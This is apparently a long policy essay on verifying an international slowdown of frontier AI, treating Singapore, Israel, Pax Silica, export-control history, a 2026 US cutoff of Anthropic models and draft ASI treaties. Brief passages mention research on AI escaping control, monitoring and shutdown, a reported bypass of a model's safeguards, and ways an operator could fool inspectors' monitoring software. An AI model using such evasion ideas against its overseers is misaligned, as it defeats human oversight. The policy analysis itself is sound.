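Smuggled processors are a greater threat to a slowdown when they are concentrated in a few hands. A single data centre with 140,000 of them could support a very large training run, whereas if they were spread among hundreds of buyers, each could run existing models but few could train a frontier model. Inspectors should therefore prioritise finding large clusters.

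### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries. The following month the participants published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Contributors included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part. The document is a research agenda and does not commit the contributors' governments or employers to anything.

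The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, including by escaping human control. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result. Control covers work after a system is in use, such as monitoring it and making sure it can be shut down.

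The contributors also looked for work that competitors could safely share. They compared it to aviation, where rival manufacturers exchange safety information because every crash hurts the whole industry. For example, better tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon need not help anyone build a stronger model. Some of this research could support a slowdown, since governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they can measure those abilities. But the contributors did not agree on a limit for training or on when to stop.

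### What a neutral state could add

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel that Washington and Beijing set up for AI incidents as an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Singapore could host such a staff. It has hosted sensitive meetings before, including one in 2015 between Xi and Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou. That was the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949, and neither had to recognise the other's government.

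Singapore could also supply testers. American and Chinese laboratories would not give their model weights to each other's countries, but they might let a third party run agreed tests in a secure room and report only the results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has some relevant experience because it helped lead joint tests of AI models by several countries' government institutes in 2025. But China did not take part, and testing a model with its developer's cooperation is easier than finding a secret training run.

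Singapore has tried to keep the trust of both great powers. Balakrishnan told parliament in 2025, while discussing export controls, that he had to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". Beijing may still doubt Singapore's neutrality, because the country hosts US Navy ships, buys American fighter aircraft and has signed the Pax Silica declaration. Members of Congress have doubts too. In January 2025 some of them named Singapore when they urged the White House to require strict licences for countries that would not act against chip shipments to China.

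Neutral inspectors failed at a similar task after the Korean War. The 1953 armistice limited the weapons that either side could bring into Korea, and teams from four countries watched ten ports of entry. The American-led side had chosen Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans had chosen Poland and Czechoslovakia. The American-led command complained that the North was bringing in weapons elsewhere and that the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors were obstructing inspections, and in 1956 it ended the inspections in the South. The inspectors could report violations but not stop them, and could not search wherever they wanted. Inspectors based in Singapore would face the same limits unless both great powers gave them access to other countries' data centres.

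Singapore's diplomatic role is limited because hosting a meeting binds no one. Great powers that want an agreement can meet anywhere, and a good host cannot make them accept one they do not want. The history of nuclear testing suggests that a neutral state can still help by starting technical work before the powers are ready to agree. In 1976, on a proposal from neutral Sweden, an international group of scientists began work on detecting underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet experts took part for two decades, even when their governments had little interest in a complete ban. When negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, they could build its monitoring network on the group's work.

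That network now operates worldwide, but the treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Singapore could similarly help prepare ways to verify an AI slowdown before the great powers agree to one. This work would need to move much faster than the nuclear scientists' work did, because the models and hardware inspectors would have to check change every year.

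## Israel, AI talent and security software

Israel contributes to AI mainly through its researchers and software, both of which can leave the country without passing through customs. Shipping records would therefore show little of its contribution, though they would help inspectors follow processors through Singapore. The United States has pressed Israel over sensitive exports several times since the 1990s and has usually got what it asked for. Those disputes concerned Israel's sales to other countries, but an AI slowdown would also restrict what Israelis may develop at home.

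### Researchers, networking chips and data centres

Israel is Nvidia's largest development centre outside the United States, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia doubles down on its 'second home' Israel*. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put its Israeli workforce at about 6,200. An executive has since told the newspaper Calcalist that the company plans to double that number, according to NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": Nvidia намерена удвоить свой штат в Израиле* (2026).

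Many of these employees work on networking equipment. Nvidia entered the business by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in a $6.9 billion deal announced in 2019. During a training run, thousands of processors constantly exchange results, and a slow network leaves them idle. Israeli teams develop several of Nvidia's key networking products, including the BlueField-4 chip, according to the technology news site CTech. The networking business brought in about $21 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, or 18 per cent of its revenue (Globes' *Nvidia Israel Q3 revenue jumped to $21b* (2026)).

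Inspectors could count networking equipment much as they could count memory. If a buyer declared 10,000 processors but had bought enough switches for 50,000, inspectors could ask why. China also has some influence over the networking business, because its regulators attached conditions when they approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. In September 2025 they made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by obeying American export controls.

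Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It has raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). An industry executive quoted in Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* said that the whole staff works on one project and that there is "no real separation" between the two offices. If a rule stopped the project only in California, the staff in Tel Aviv could continue it.

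American companies have also been buying Israel's largest security firms. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which protects data stored with cloud companies, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls who can log in to sensitive systems. A smaller Israeli company, Irregular, has tested how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic can carry out cyberattacks.

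Israel has had little computing power of its own. On 30 November Nvidia (2026) announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its processors there in phases through 2030. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) estimates a 20-fold increase, which implies that the country has about 10,000 today. The new sites would use 450 to 500 megawatts, about a tenth of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. Half of the processors would go to the Israeli company SDS, which serves Google and Microsoft. The schedule could slip, because Israel's electricity regulator stopped licensing new data centres in July and had not resumed by the end of November.

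### Protecting model weights and checking promises

A slowdown agreement could fail even if every party kept its promises, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run and improve the model elsewhere. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five levels of protection. These range from stopping amateurs to withstanding a determined operation by the most capable states, and the researchers judged that no company could yet reach the highest level. Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular.

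Security software could also let inspectors check a data centre without seeing its customers' model weights or data. Some processors hold a secret key and can use it to sign a statement identifying the program they are running. An inspector would compare the statement with a list of approved programs. An approved program could add up the operations in each job and raise an alarm as the total approached the limit.

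Networking chips could provide a second check, because a large training run keeps thousands of processors exchanging data for weeks, while answering customers' questions usually involves much smaller groups. These checks don't work if the operator can extract the key or alter the program, so before relying on the system, inspectors would need skilled people to attack it.

Those people could also help a government to cheat. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010 while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Someone hiding a forbidden training run would want to fake the readings on an inspector's instruments in the same way.

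China would therefore be unlikely to trust monitoring software written in Israel. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. Experts from both great powers would probably have to examine the code and build it themselves. Israeli companies could still protect laboratories on the American side, but Washington would want to be sure that they did not sell anyone else the means of breaking into those laboratories.

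### A cancelled sale of radar aircraft

In the 1990s the state-owned Israel Aircraft Industries agreed to fit its Phalcon radar to a Russian-built aircraft for China. The radar could track distant aircraft and help commanders direct fighters towards them. The first plane would cost $250 million, and China was expected to buy more. American officials feared that China would use the planes against Taiwanese or American forces, and by late 1999 they were pressing Israel to cancel the sale.

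Israel said the radar contained no American technology, so American export law gave Washington no veto. But Israel received almost $3 billion a year in American aid. The chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for that aid threatened to hold back $250 million, the price of one aircraft. Prime Minister Ehud Barak cancelled the sale in July 2000, about eight months after the dispute became public. He was then at Camp David for peace talks with the Palestinians, where he needed President Bill Clinton's help.

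Israel lost the trust of a major customer and reportedly paid China about $350 million over the cancelled sale, including a refund of what China had already paid. Israel later sold three Phalcon aircraft to India for $1.1 billion with American approval. China developed its own radar aircraft, which entered service within a few years, so the United States gained only a limited delay by stopping the sale.

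### The Harpy drones and a new export law

The Phalcon dispute did not change how Israel licensed its arms exports. Israel had also sold China the Harpy, a drone that circles an area until it detects a radar and then crashes into it. In 2004 China sent some Harpy equipment back to Israel for what the Israelis called routine maintenance. American officials believed the work was an upgrade and demanded that Israel not return the equipment.

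The Pentagon suspended Israel from the F-35 fighter development programme and refused to deal with Amos Yaron, the senior official in Israel's defence ministry. In August 2005 the two defence ministries signed an understanding on sensitive exports, and Yaron left his post that year. Israel returned to the F-35 programme in 2006. Its parliament passed the Defence Export Control Law in 2007, about two and a half years after the dispute became public.

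The law requires companies to get one licence before marketing defence products abroad and another before exporting them. It also covers knowledge and services and gives the foreign ministry a formal role in decisions. Israel is not known to have sold China any major weapons since. The F-35 suspension was an effective penalty because Israel wanted the aircraft for its own air force and nobody else could supply an equivalent. In the condition A + pS > G, the value of American access, A, far exceeded the profit from servicing a few drones.

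### NSO and the limits of licensing

NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner's knowledge. The Israeli defence ministry licensed Pegasus sales to foreign governments under the 2007 law. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, on its export blacklist. The department said the two companies had supplied tools that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials.

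American suppliers now needed licences to sell to NSO, and the department would refuse them by default. The State Department said it was taking no action against Israel itself, so the demand for tighter Israeli rules was mostly implicit. Israel responded quickly. Later that month Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. In December the ministry required buyers to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and specified that criticising a government did not count as either.

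These changes took about five weeks because officials could make them without a new law. They did not guarantee that buyers would behave better, since the ministry still relied on the buyers' promises and could not inspect their secret services. NSO lost business, dismissed staff and replaced its chief executive, but survived. It was still on the blacklist in 2025, when American investors bought control of it.

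Some of the industry's experts also moved beyond the ministry's reach. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, had already built a spyware business in Cyprus and Greece. By 2024 other Israeli specialists had founded companies in Barcelona, partly to avoid the stricter licensing at home. The United States imposed financial sanctions on Dilian personally in March 2024. Such sanctions can hinder a known executive, but investigators must first identify the people doing the work.

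Israel gave way in all three disputes, but it lost only particular customers and kept the radar, the drones and the ability to break into phones for its own forces. Washington had much less success when it tried to restrain Israel's nuclear programme at Dimona. If Israel's government decided that it needed advanced AI for its defence, a ban on large training runs would resemble the Dimona demand more than the three disputes.

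In a partial counterexample, the Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11 in August 1987 to stop developing its own fighter aircraft, the Lavi. American aid had paid for much of the project, but the Pentagon had turned against it as too expensive, and Israel could buy American F-16s instead. The narrow vote shows how hard the decision was even with a good substitute available. Israel might similarly accept a limit on training if it could rely on access to strong American models, but it would want assurance that access to those models and their updates would continue during a war.

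### Following the lists without joining the groups

Israel belongs to none of the four main groups that write international export control lists: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. It follows their rules through its own laws, so Israeli companies need licences for much the same goods as companies in member countries.

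The habit began partly as a way to avoid American penalties. In 1991 American officials concluded that Israel had helped South Africa develop ballistic missiles, a finding that could have led to sanctions under US law. President George H. W. Bush waived them after Israel promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. Israel avoided the sanctions without joining the regime, much as countries outside CoCom could get easier licences by copying its controls.

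Staying outside also spares Israel some difficult questions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group expects new members to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined, and any existing member can block an application. But Israel has no vote on the lists it copies. It also does not automatically receive the confidential notices members send one another about sales they have refused, so an Israeli official could unknowingly approve a buyer that several other countries had turned away. Members, in turn, have no regular meeting at which to question an Israeli decision.

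Israel has behaved well outside the groups but has not received all the benefits of membership. The Biden administration's rule on AI chips put it in the middle tier, and it is not in the trusted group that the UAE joined in July 2026. Israel has been more willing to join less demanding groups. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

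Israel could treat an AI agreement in the same way, by writing the limit on training into its own law without signing the treaty. That would suit a government that dislikes foreign supervision. Parliament could update the limit without reopening negotiations, but it could also repeal it. A public declaration would be somewhat stronger, because the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding.

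The larger difficulty is verification. An export list specifies which goods need licences, and customs officers can check shipments against it, but a limit on training can only be checked by examining what happens inside data centres. Copying such a limit into Israeli law would do little to reassure Beijing unless Israel also admitted inspectors, and it has refused to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear site at Dimona.

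### Can an agreement hold researchers in place?

AI researchers already move easily between countries. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the most accomplished 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China. Many of the researchers at American institutions had come from abroad, and among those in the top 20 per cent, slightly more had first studied in China than in the United States. The figures are now four years old and leave out secret work, but they show that the field was concentrated in a few countries and that national origin did little to determine where people worked.

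Israeli technology workers also move abroad. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, found that about 8,300 left the country for a long period between October 2023 and July 2024, roughly 2 per cent of the sector's workforce. Most did not work on frontier AI, but Safe Superintelligence employs so few people that a group the size of its whole staff could leave without noticeably changing such a total.

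A small group can matter a great deal if someone funds and equips it. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. By December it had released a model that roughly matched the one OpenAI had used to launch ChatGPT a year earlier. In chipmaking, the Taiwanese engineer Liang Mong-song left TSMC and helped first Samsung and then SMIC make more advanced chips. A Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but he had already been there for several years.

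Governments have tried to control weapons scientists by paying them, restricting them and punishing them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan funded civilian research for tens of thousands of former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 study, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. The grants may have changed their minds, or may have gone to scientists who already had better prospects.

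The same method would be expensive in AI. A modest grant was valuable to a physicist whose Russian institute had stopped paying salaries, whereas the best AI researchers can already earn millions of dollars a year. An agreement could instead make permitted work more attractive by providing safety research with funding and plenty of computing power. That would attract researchers who want to do interesting work legally, but not those who believe the forbidden project is the most important work there is.

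A country's laws can restrict some people even after they leave. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay $1.7 million to settle charges that they had provided hacking services in the UAE without American licences. US rules issued in October 2022 also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and companies withdrew American staff within days. These rules worked because the people they covered wanted to keep their citizenship, careers or ability to go home.

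Israel has gone further in a few cases. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Dimona to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison, and after his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country. A similar ban on thousands of engineers who know no state secrets would be harder to impose, because Israel's Basic Law on human dignity gives everyone the right to leave and the technology industry would probably oppose it. Treaty drafters have proposed bans on assisting forbidden research abroad, but each state would still need a law that its own courts would enforce.

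Controlling research through employers is more practical. Most Israelis who have worked on very large AI systems are employed by American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. If Washington limited those companies' research worldwide, the limit would apply to their Israeli offices without any action by Israel's government. Employees could resign, but it would be easier to notice several specialists suddenly leaving the same laboratory than an email containing their ideas. Intelligence officers discovered South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear work partly by watching people in this way.

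### How much researchers can do without compute

The best reply to worries about researchers moving is that they can achieve little without compute. Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan still had to buy equipment from many foreign suppliers, and did not have enough enriched uranium for a bomb until about the mid-1980s. Liang's knowledge likewise helped SMIC greatly, but the company still lacked EUV machines.

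Sutskever's company set out to succeed through new ideas, but it accepted an investment from Nvidia that should let it use ten times as much computing power within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Paolo Guglielmini, the executive who spoke to Calcalist, said a shortage of computing power at home would no longer force Israeli start-ups to work abroad, NEWSru.co.il reports. Much Israeli AI work has therefore depended until now on data centres in other countries.

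The planned expansion will weaken this reply in Israel itself. Suppose a modern AI processor performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would take nearly four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in South Korea's AI law. The 100,000 processors that SDS expects by 2029 could do it in about 12 days if they were all connected at one site. Frontier training runs will be larger by then, but a forbidden experiment might not need one that large. If AI systems also take over more of the research, computing power and access to those systems will matter more, and the number of human researchers less.

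A limit would therefore be easiest to negotiate with Israel before most of the new processors arrive. The United States has less experience using chips as leverage with Israel than with the UAE, because it left Israel out when it began requiring licences for chips bound for the Gulf in 2023. Congress might resist conditions on a close ally, and Israel would have a strong case for exempting its armed forces. But the processors will arrive in stages through 2030, and Washington can require Nvidia to get permission before selling them to any country. If Israel rejected a limit, Washington could hold back later deliveries without having to recover those already installed.

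## Pax Silica and American control over access to models

The US government can withhold American AI models as well as processors. Pax Silica, the American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain, promises better access to both. South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the UAE are members and Taiwan attends as a guest, so Pax Silica is the closest existing group to one that could bring these states into a slowdown agreement. In June 2026, however, the US government barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models, and its Pax Silica partners lost access too.

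### How the club grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reported that Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

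Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site, and the UAE signed a few days later. India signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it hosted. Bhandari (2026) writes that few had expected India to join so soon, since it had taken no part in the founding.

Ten more nations signed the declaration in the week of the second summit, in late June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The State Department then put the total at 24, according to *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026) from CNA, Taiwan's news agency. Taiwan also attended this summit, again without signing. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

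Newer members have changed the group's character. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an early Spanish analysis, explained that Washington had left out India and several South-East Asian countries because they lacked frontier capabilities at any critical stage of chip production. By June, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama had joined, according to Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These countries can offer minerals or a shipping route, but they don't make advanced chips.

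Pax Silica has so many members, with such different interests, that they would struggle to agree on strict rules. The United States may not need them all to agree, because Pax Silica has what ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes as a hub-and-spoke design. Every member signs the same general declaration, and the United States then makes separate agreements with individual partners. For example, it could negotiate a limit on training with the UAE alone, and no other member could veto it, whereas every government in CoCom had a veto.

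### What the declarations promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text, commits its signatories to very little. In the Lithuanian government's copy, they "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend", but accept no deadline or measurable duty. The text provides for no votes, inspections or penalties. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to a Euronews report that Tao cites.

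In the clause that matters most to smaller states, members say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The stack is everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and software, and the declaration lists "frontier foundation models" as part of it. Members therefore have a written but unenforceable basis for expecting access to the best American models.

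In another clause, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The word "respective" lets each government keep its own export rules, so Singapore could sign without giving up its position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

The money on offer is modest. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, a thousandth of what Taiwanese companies have promised to invest in the United States. In August it invited bids of up to $50 million to build a system that would verify cargo and speed it through customs, starting in Panama. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, found no public record of how much of the fund Congress had provided or who had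 won the Panama contract.

Members probably care more about their standing with the US government. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help build the American AI supply chain, from clients, which only buy from it. It expects the United States to serve allies first in a crisis. That priority would be valuable, but the declaration contains no such promise.

Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The signatories included South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the UAE, but not Taiwan. The declaration defines which technologies and infrastructure the group wants to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The protected technologies include software, knowledge and components whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile country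 a military or intelligence advantage. Frontier model weights appear to fit that description.

The ten countries also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation" policy. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the new text still contains no trade bans or treaty obligations, and that each government will decide later what to do.

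### Whether Pax Silica could carry safety limits

Pax Silica's statement on AI policy would be an awkward starting point for a slowdown. At the June summit, 35 countries, including some outside the group, endorsed it, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports "a pro-growth regulatory environment", cross-border investment, joint exports of AI technology and wider access to computing power. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

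Two aims of the Pax Silica statement would conflict with strict limits on AI. An agreement that capped the world's computing power for AI would restrict the data centres the signatories want to build. The statement also favours "open" models alongside closed ones, and a government cannot recall a model once its developer has let anyone download the weights.

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes him as saying "there's no ceiling to technology". Many governments joined Pax Silica to get more AI sooner, and they would have reason to feel misled if it asked them to stop.

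The texts are informal, however, which leaves room for change. CoCom was just as informal, yet it lasted for more than four decades because its members feared the Soviet Union and the United States kept pressing them. In June, Helberg acknowledged threats to infrastructure and cyber security. A rule against stealing model weights or diverting chips would fit that outlook and the San Francisco definitions, and the working group on security could draft it. A limit on what members train for themselves would require Washington to change its own policy first.

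China's absence is a greater obstacle. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). A training limit agreed only within Pax Silica would not bind Chinese laboratories, so it would have the same weakness as South Korea's missile guidelines. The group would be more useful after a deal between the United States and China, when Washington could use it to secure the cooperation of the states on its side.

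### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public because it judged the model too dangerous. It let a few dozen companies and the US government test what the model could do, including finding security flaws in widely used software. In June it released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order stated that the review was voluntary and that no developer needed a licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement.

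Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about this, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

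The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no quick way to tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company and one of its customers, sued the government because Legion's staff in Canada had lost access.

The second letter came on 26 June, during the Pax Silica summit in Washington. It exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. It did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the first exemption did not cover allied governments.

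OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also began with a limited release. The Trump administration asked the company to start with a small group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. Foreign customers' access again depended on the companies' own terms and on a nominally voluntary review.

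The legal basis for the restriction was doubtful. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction applied to users in every country.

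The department withdrew its restriction a week after Legion sued, before a court could rule on it. Anthropic had obeyed the restriction within hours. Companies that need the government's goodwill may comply first and leave others to challenge a restriction in court, so the threat of another cutoff is credible even if a judge might eventually reject it.

### How the five states responded

All five attended the Pax Silica summit, which opened 13 days after the first letter. Taiwan sent a delegation, and the UAE's delegates met those of South Korea, Singapore and Israel. The UAE also joined the statement on AI opportunity. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the minister who led the UAE delegation promised investment and shared projects but did not mention the cutoff.

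Europe's public protest was stronger. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the embargo "another wake-up call", as Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. But the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as good for business and for Europe's technological independence. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that French critics described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

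The restraint of the smaller states is limited evidence of how they would respond to another cutoff. Each wanted something else from Washington that month. The UAE was weeks away from easier access to chips, Samsung and SK Hynix needed new licences for their Chinese factories, and Taiwan was waiting for a tariff decision. The cutoff also lasted only 18 days and left other American models available. A long ban on all American models would have been a much harder test of that restraint.

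At the summit, a State Department official told The National that Pax Silica rested on the idea that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance. South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration five months later. They were evidently still willing to cooperate, though they may have seen no better option.

### What the cutoff did to American leverage

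Access to models has some advantages over chips as an inducement. The strongest models run on servers that American companies control, so a company can cut off a customer or restore service within hours. Washington has no such control over processors already installed in Abu Dhabi. Rasser points out that allied countries overwhelmingly use American frontier models, and a government or bank that had built its work around one would feel the loss immediately.

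A penalty aimed at one country would also be simpler to carry out than the June order. That order depended on each user's nationality, even for people living in the United States, so Anthropic had to shut out Americans too. Blocking accounts from a single country is routine, and American AI companies already do it to China. People could still get around a block by using foreign accounts, but a government ministry or a large company could hardly rely on that.

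The June order worked badly as an inducement because it fell on states that had done nothing wrong. Access keeps a state inside an agreement only if the state expects to lose it by leaving and keep it by staying. Let q be the chance that a state loses its access even though it obeys. Leaving then costs it only part of A, and the earlier condition becomes

(1 − q)A + pS > G

In the invented example from the beginning, the state stayed because it would lose 40 + 30 = 70 by leaving and gain only 60. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of being cut off anyway, its expected loss from leaving falls to 28 + 30 = 58, and it leaves. It would do so at any chance above one in four. An unpredictable supplier can therefore lose a partner even if the quality of its product hasn't changed.

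Partners can also reduce A by finding substitutes. Kerry writes that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control, and argues that the cutoff strengthened demand for such projects. These figures don't measure the cutoff's effect, because many such projects, including those in South Korea and the UAE, predate it. But the cutoff did give their supporters a better argument for funding them.

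Chinese models are the quicker alternative. Rasser describes them as cheaper than American models and nearly as capable, and warns that each unexpected interruption gives developers and governments another reason to switch. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a customer in Seoul or Singapore can run a copy on its own computers. If Beijing later joined a slowdown agreement, it could stop its companies from publishing new models, but it could not recall those already published.

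Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, compares the cutoff with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that year. After the disclosures, European governments began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The distrust lasted, but European customers still bought most of their cloud computing from American companies because they found few equivalents. Judging by that precedent, one short cutoff is unlikely to drive many users away. Repeated cutoffs would be more dangerous in AI, because the substitutes are closer in quality than they were in cloud computing.

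A slowdown would make access to American models less attractive over time. If the great powers capped the capability of the best models, South Korean or Emirati developers could approach the cap without breaking it, and would then need American models less. Access would be most useful for persuading states to join and for keeping them in the agreement during the first few years. After that, Washington would depend more on chips and on the states' own belief that the cap was worthwhile.

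To make American decisions more predictable, Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models. The agency could impose temporary restrictions in an emergency, but they would lapse unless outside experts confirmed the problem and the agency published a written decision within 30 days. Remedies would fit the danger, so a small flaw might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring. These rules would lower q in the condition above.

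Under the same plan, allied governments would recognise one another's security reviews, starting with an existing network of ten governments that cooperate on AI testing. South Korea and Singapore already belong to it, and Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The UAE is neither a member nor one of Rasser's proposed additions, although frontier models may one day be trained or run there.

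## Two draft treaties and their rules for states outside them

Pax Silica's declarations do not limit which models its members may train. Researchers who want a binding limit have drafted two treaties meant to stop anyone from building ASI, both with penalties for states that stay outside. One begins with the United States and China, and the other with middle powers, meaning states such as South Korea that have economic or technological weight but could not win an AI race alone. No government has adopted either text, but both put into legal form what a strict slowdown agreement might demand of the five smaller states.

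### A treaty led by the United States and China

The first draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, published it in November 2025. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods would lead to human extinction, and it wants a halt that could last for decades.

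The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, and a hundredth of the threshold in South Korea's AI law, which only triggers safety duties. South Korea's programme to build models nearly as good as the world's best would almost certainly have to stop. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, many of which anyone can already download.

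Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would also have to be in declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models there under constant monitoring. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 such processors but might have quite a hard time finding clusters of fewer than 100.

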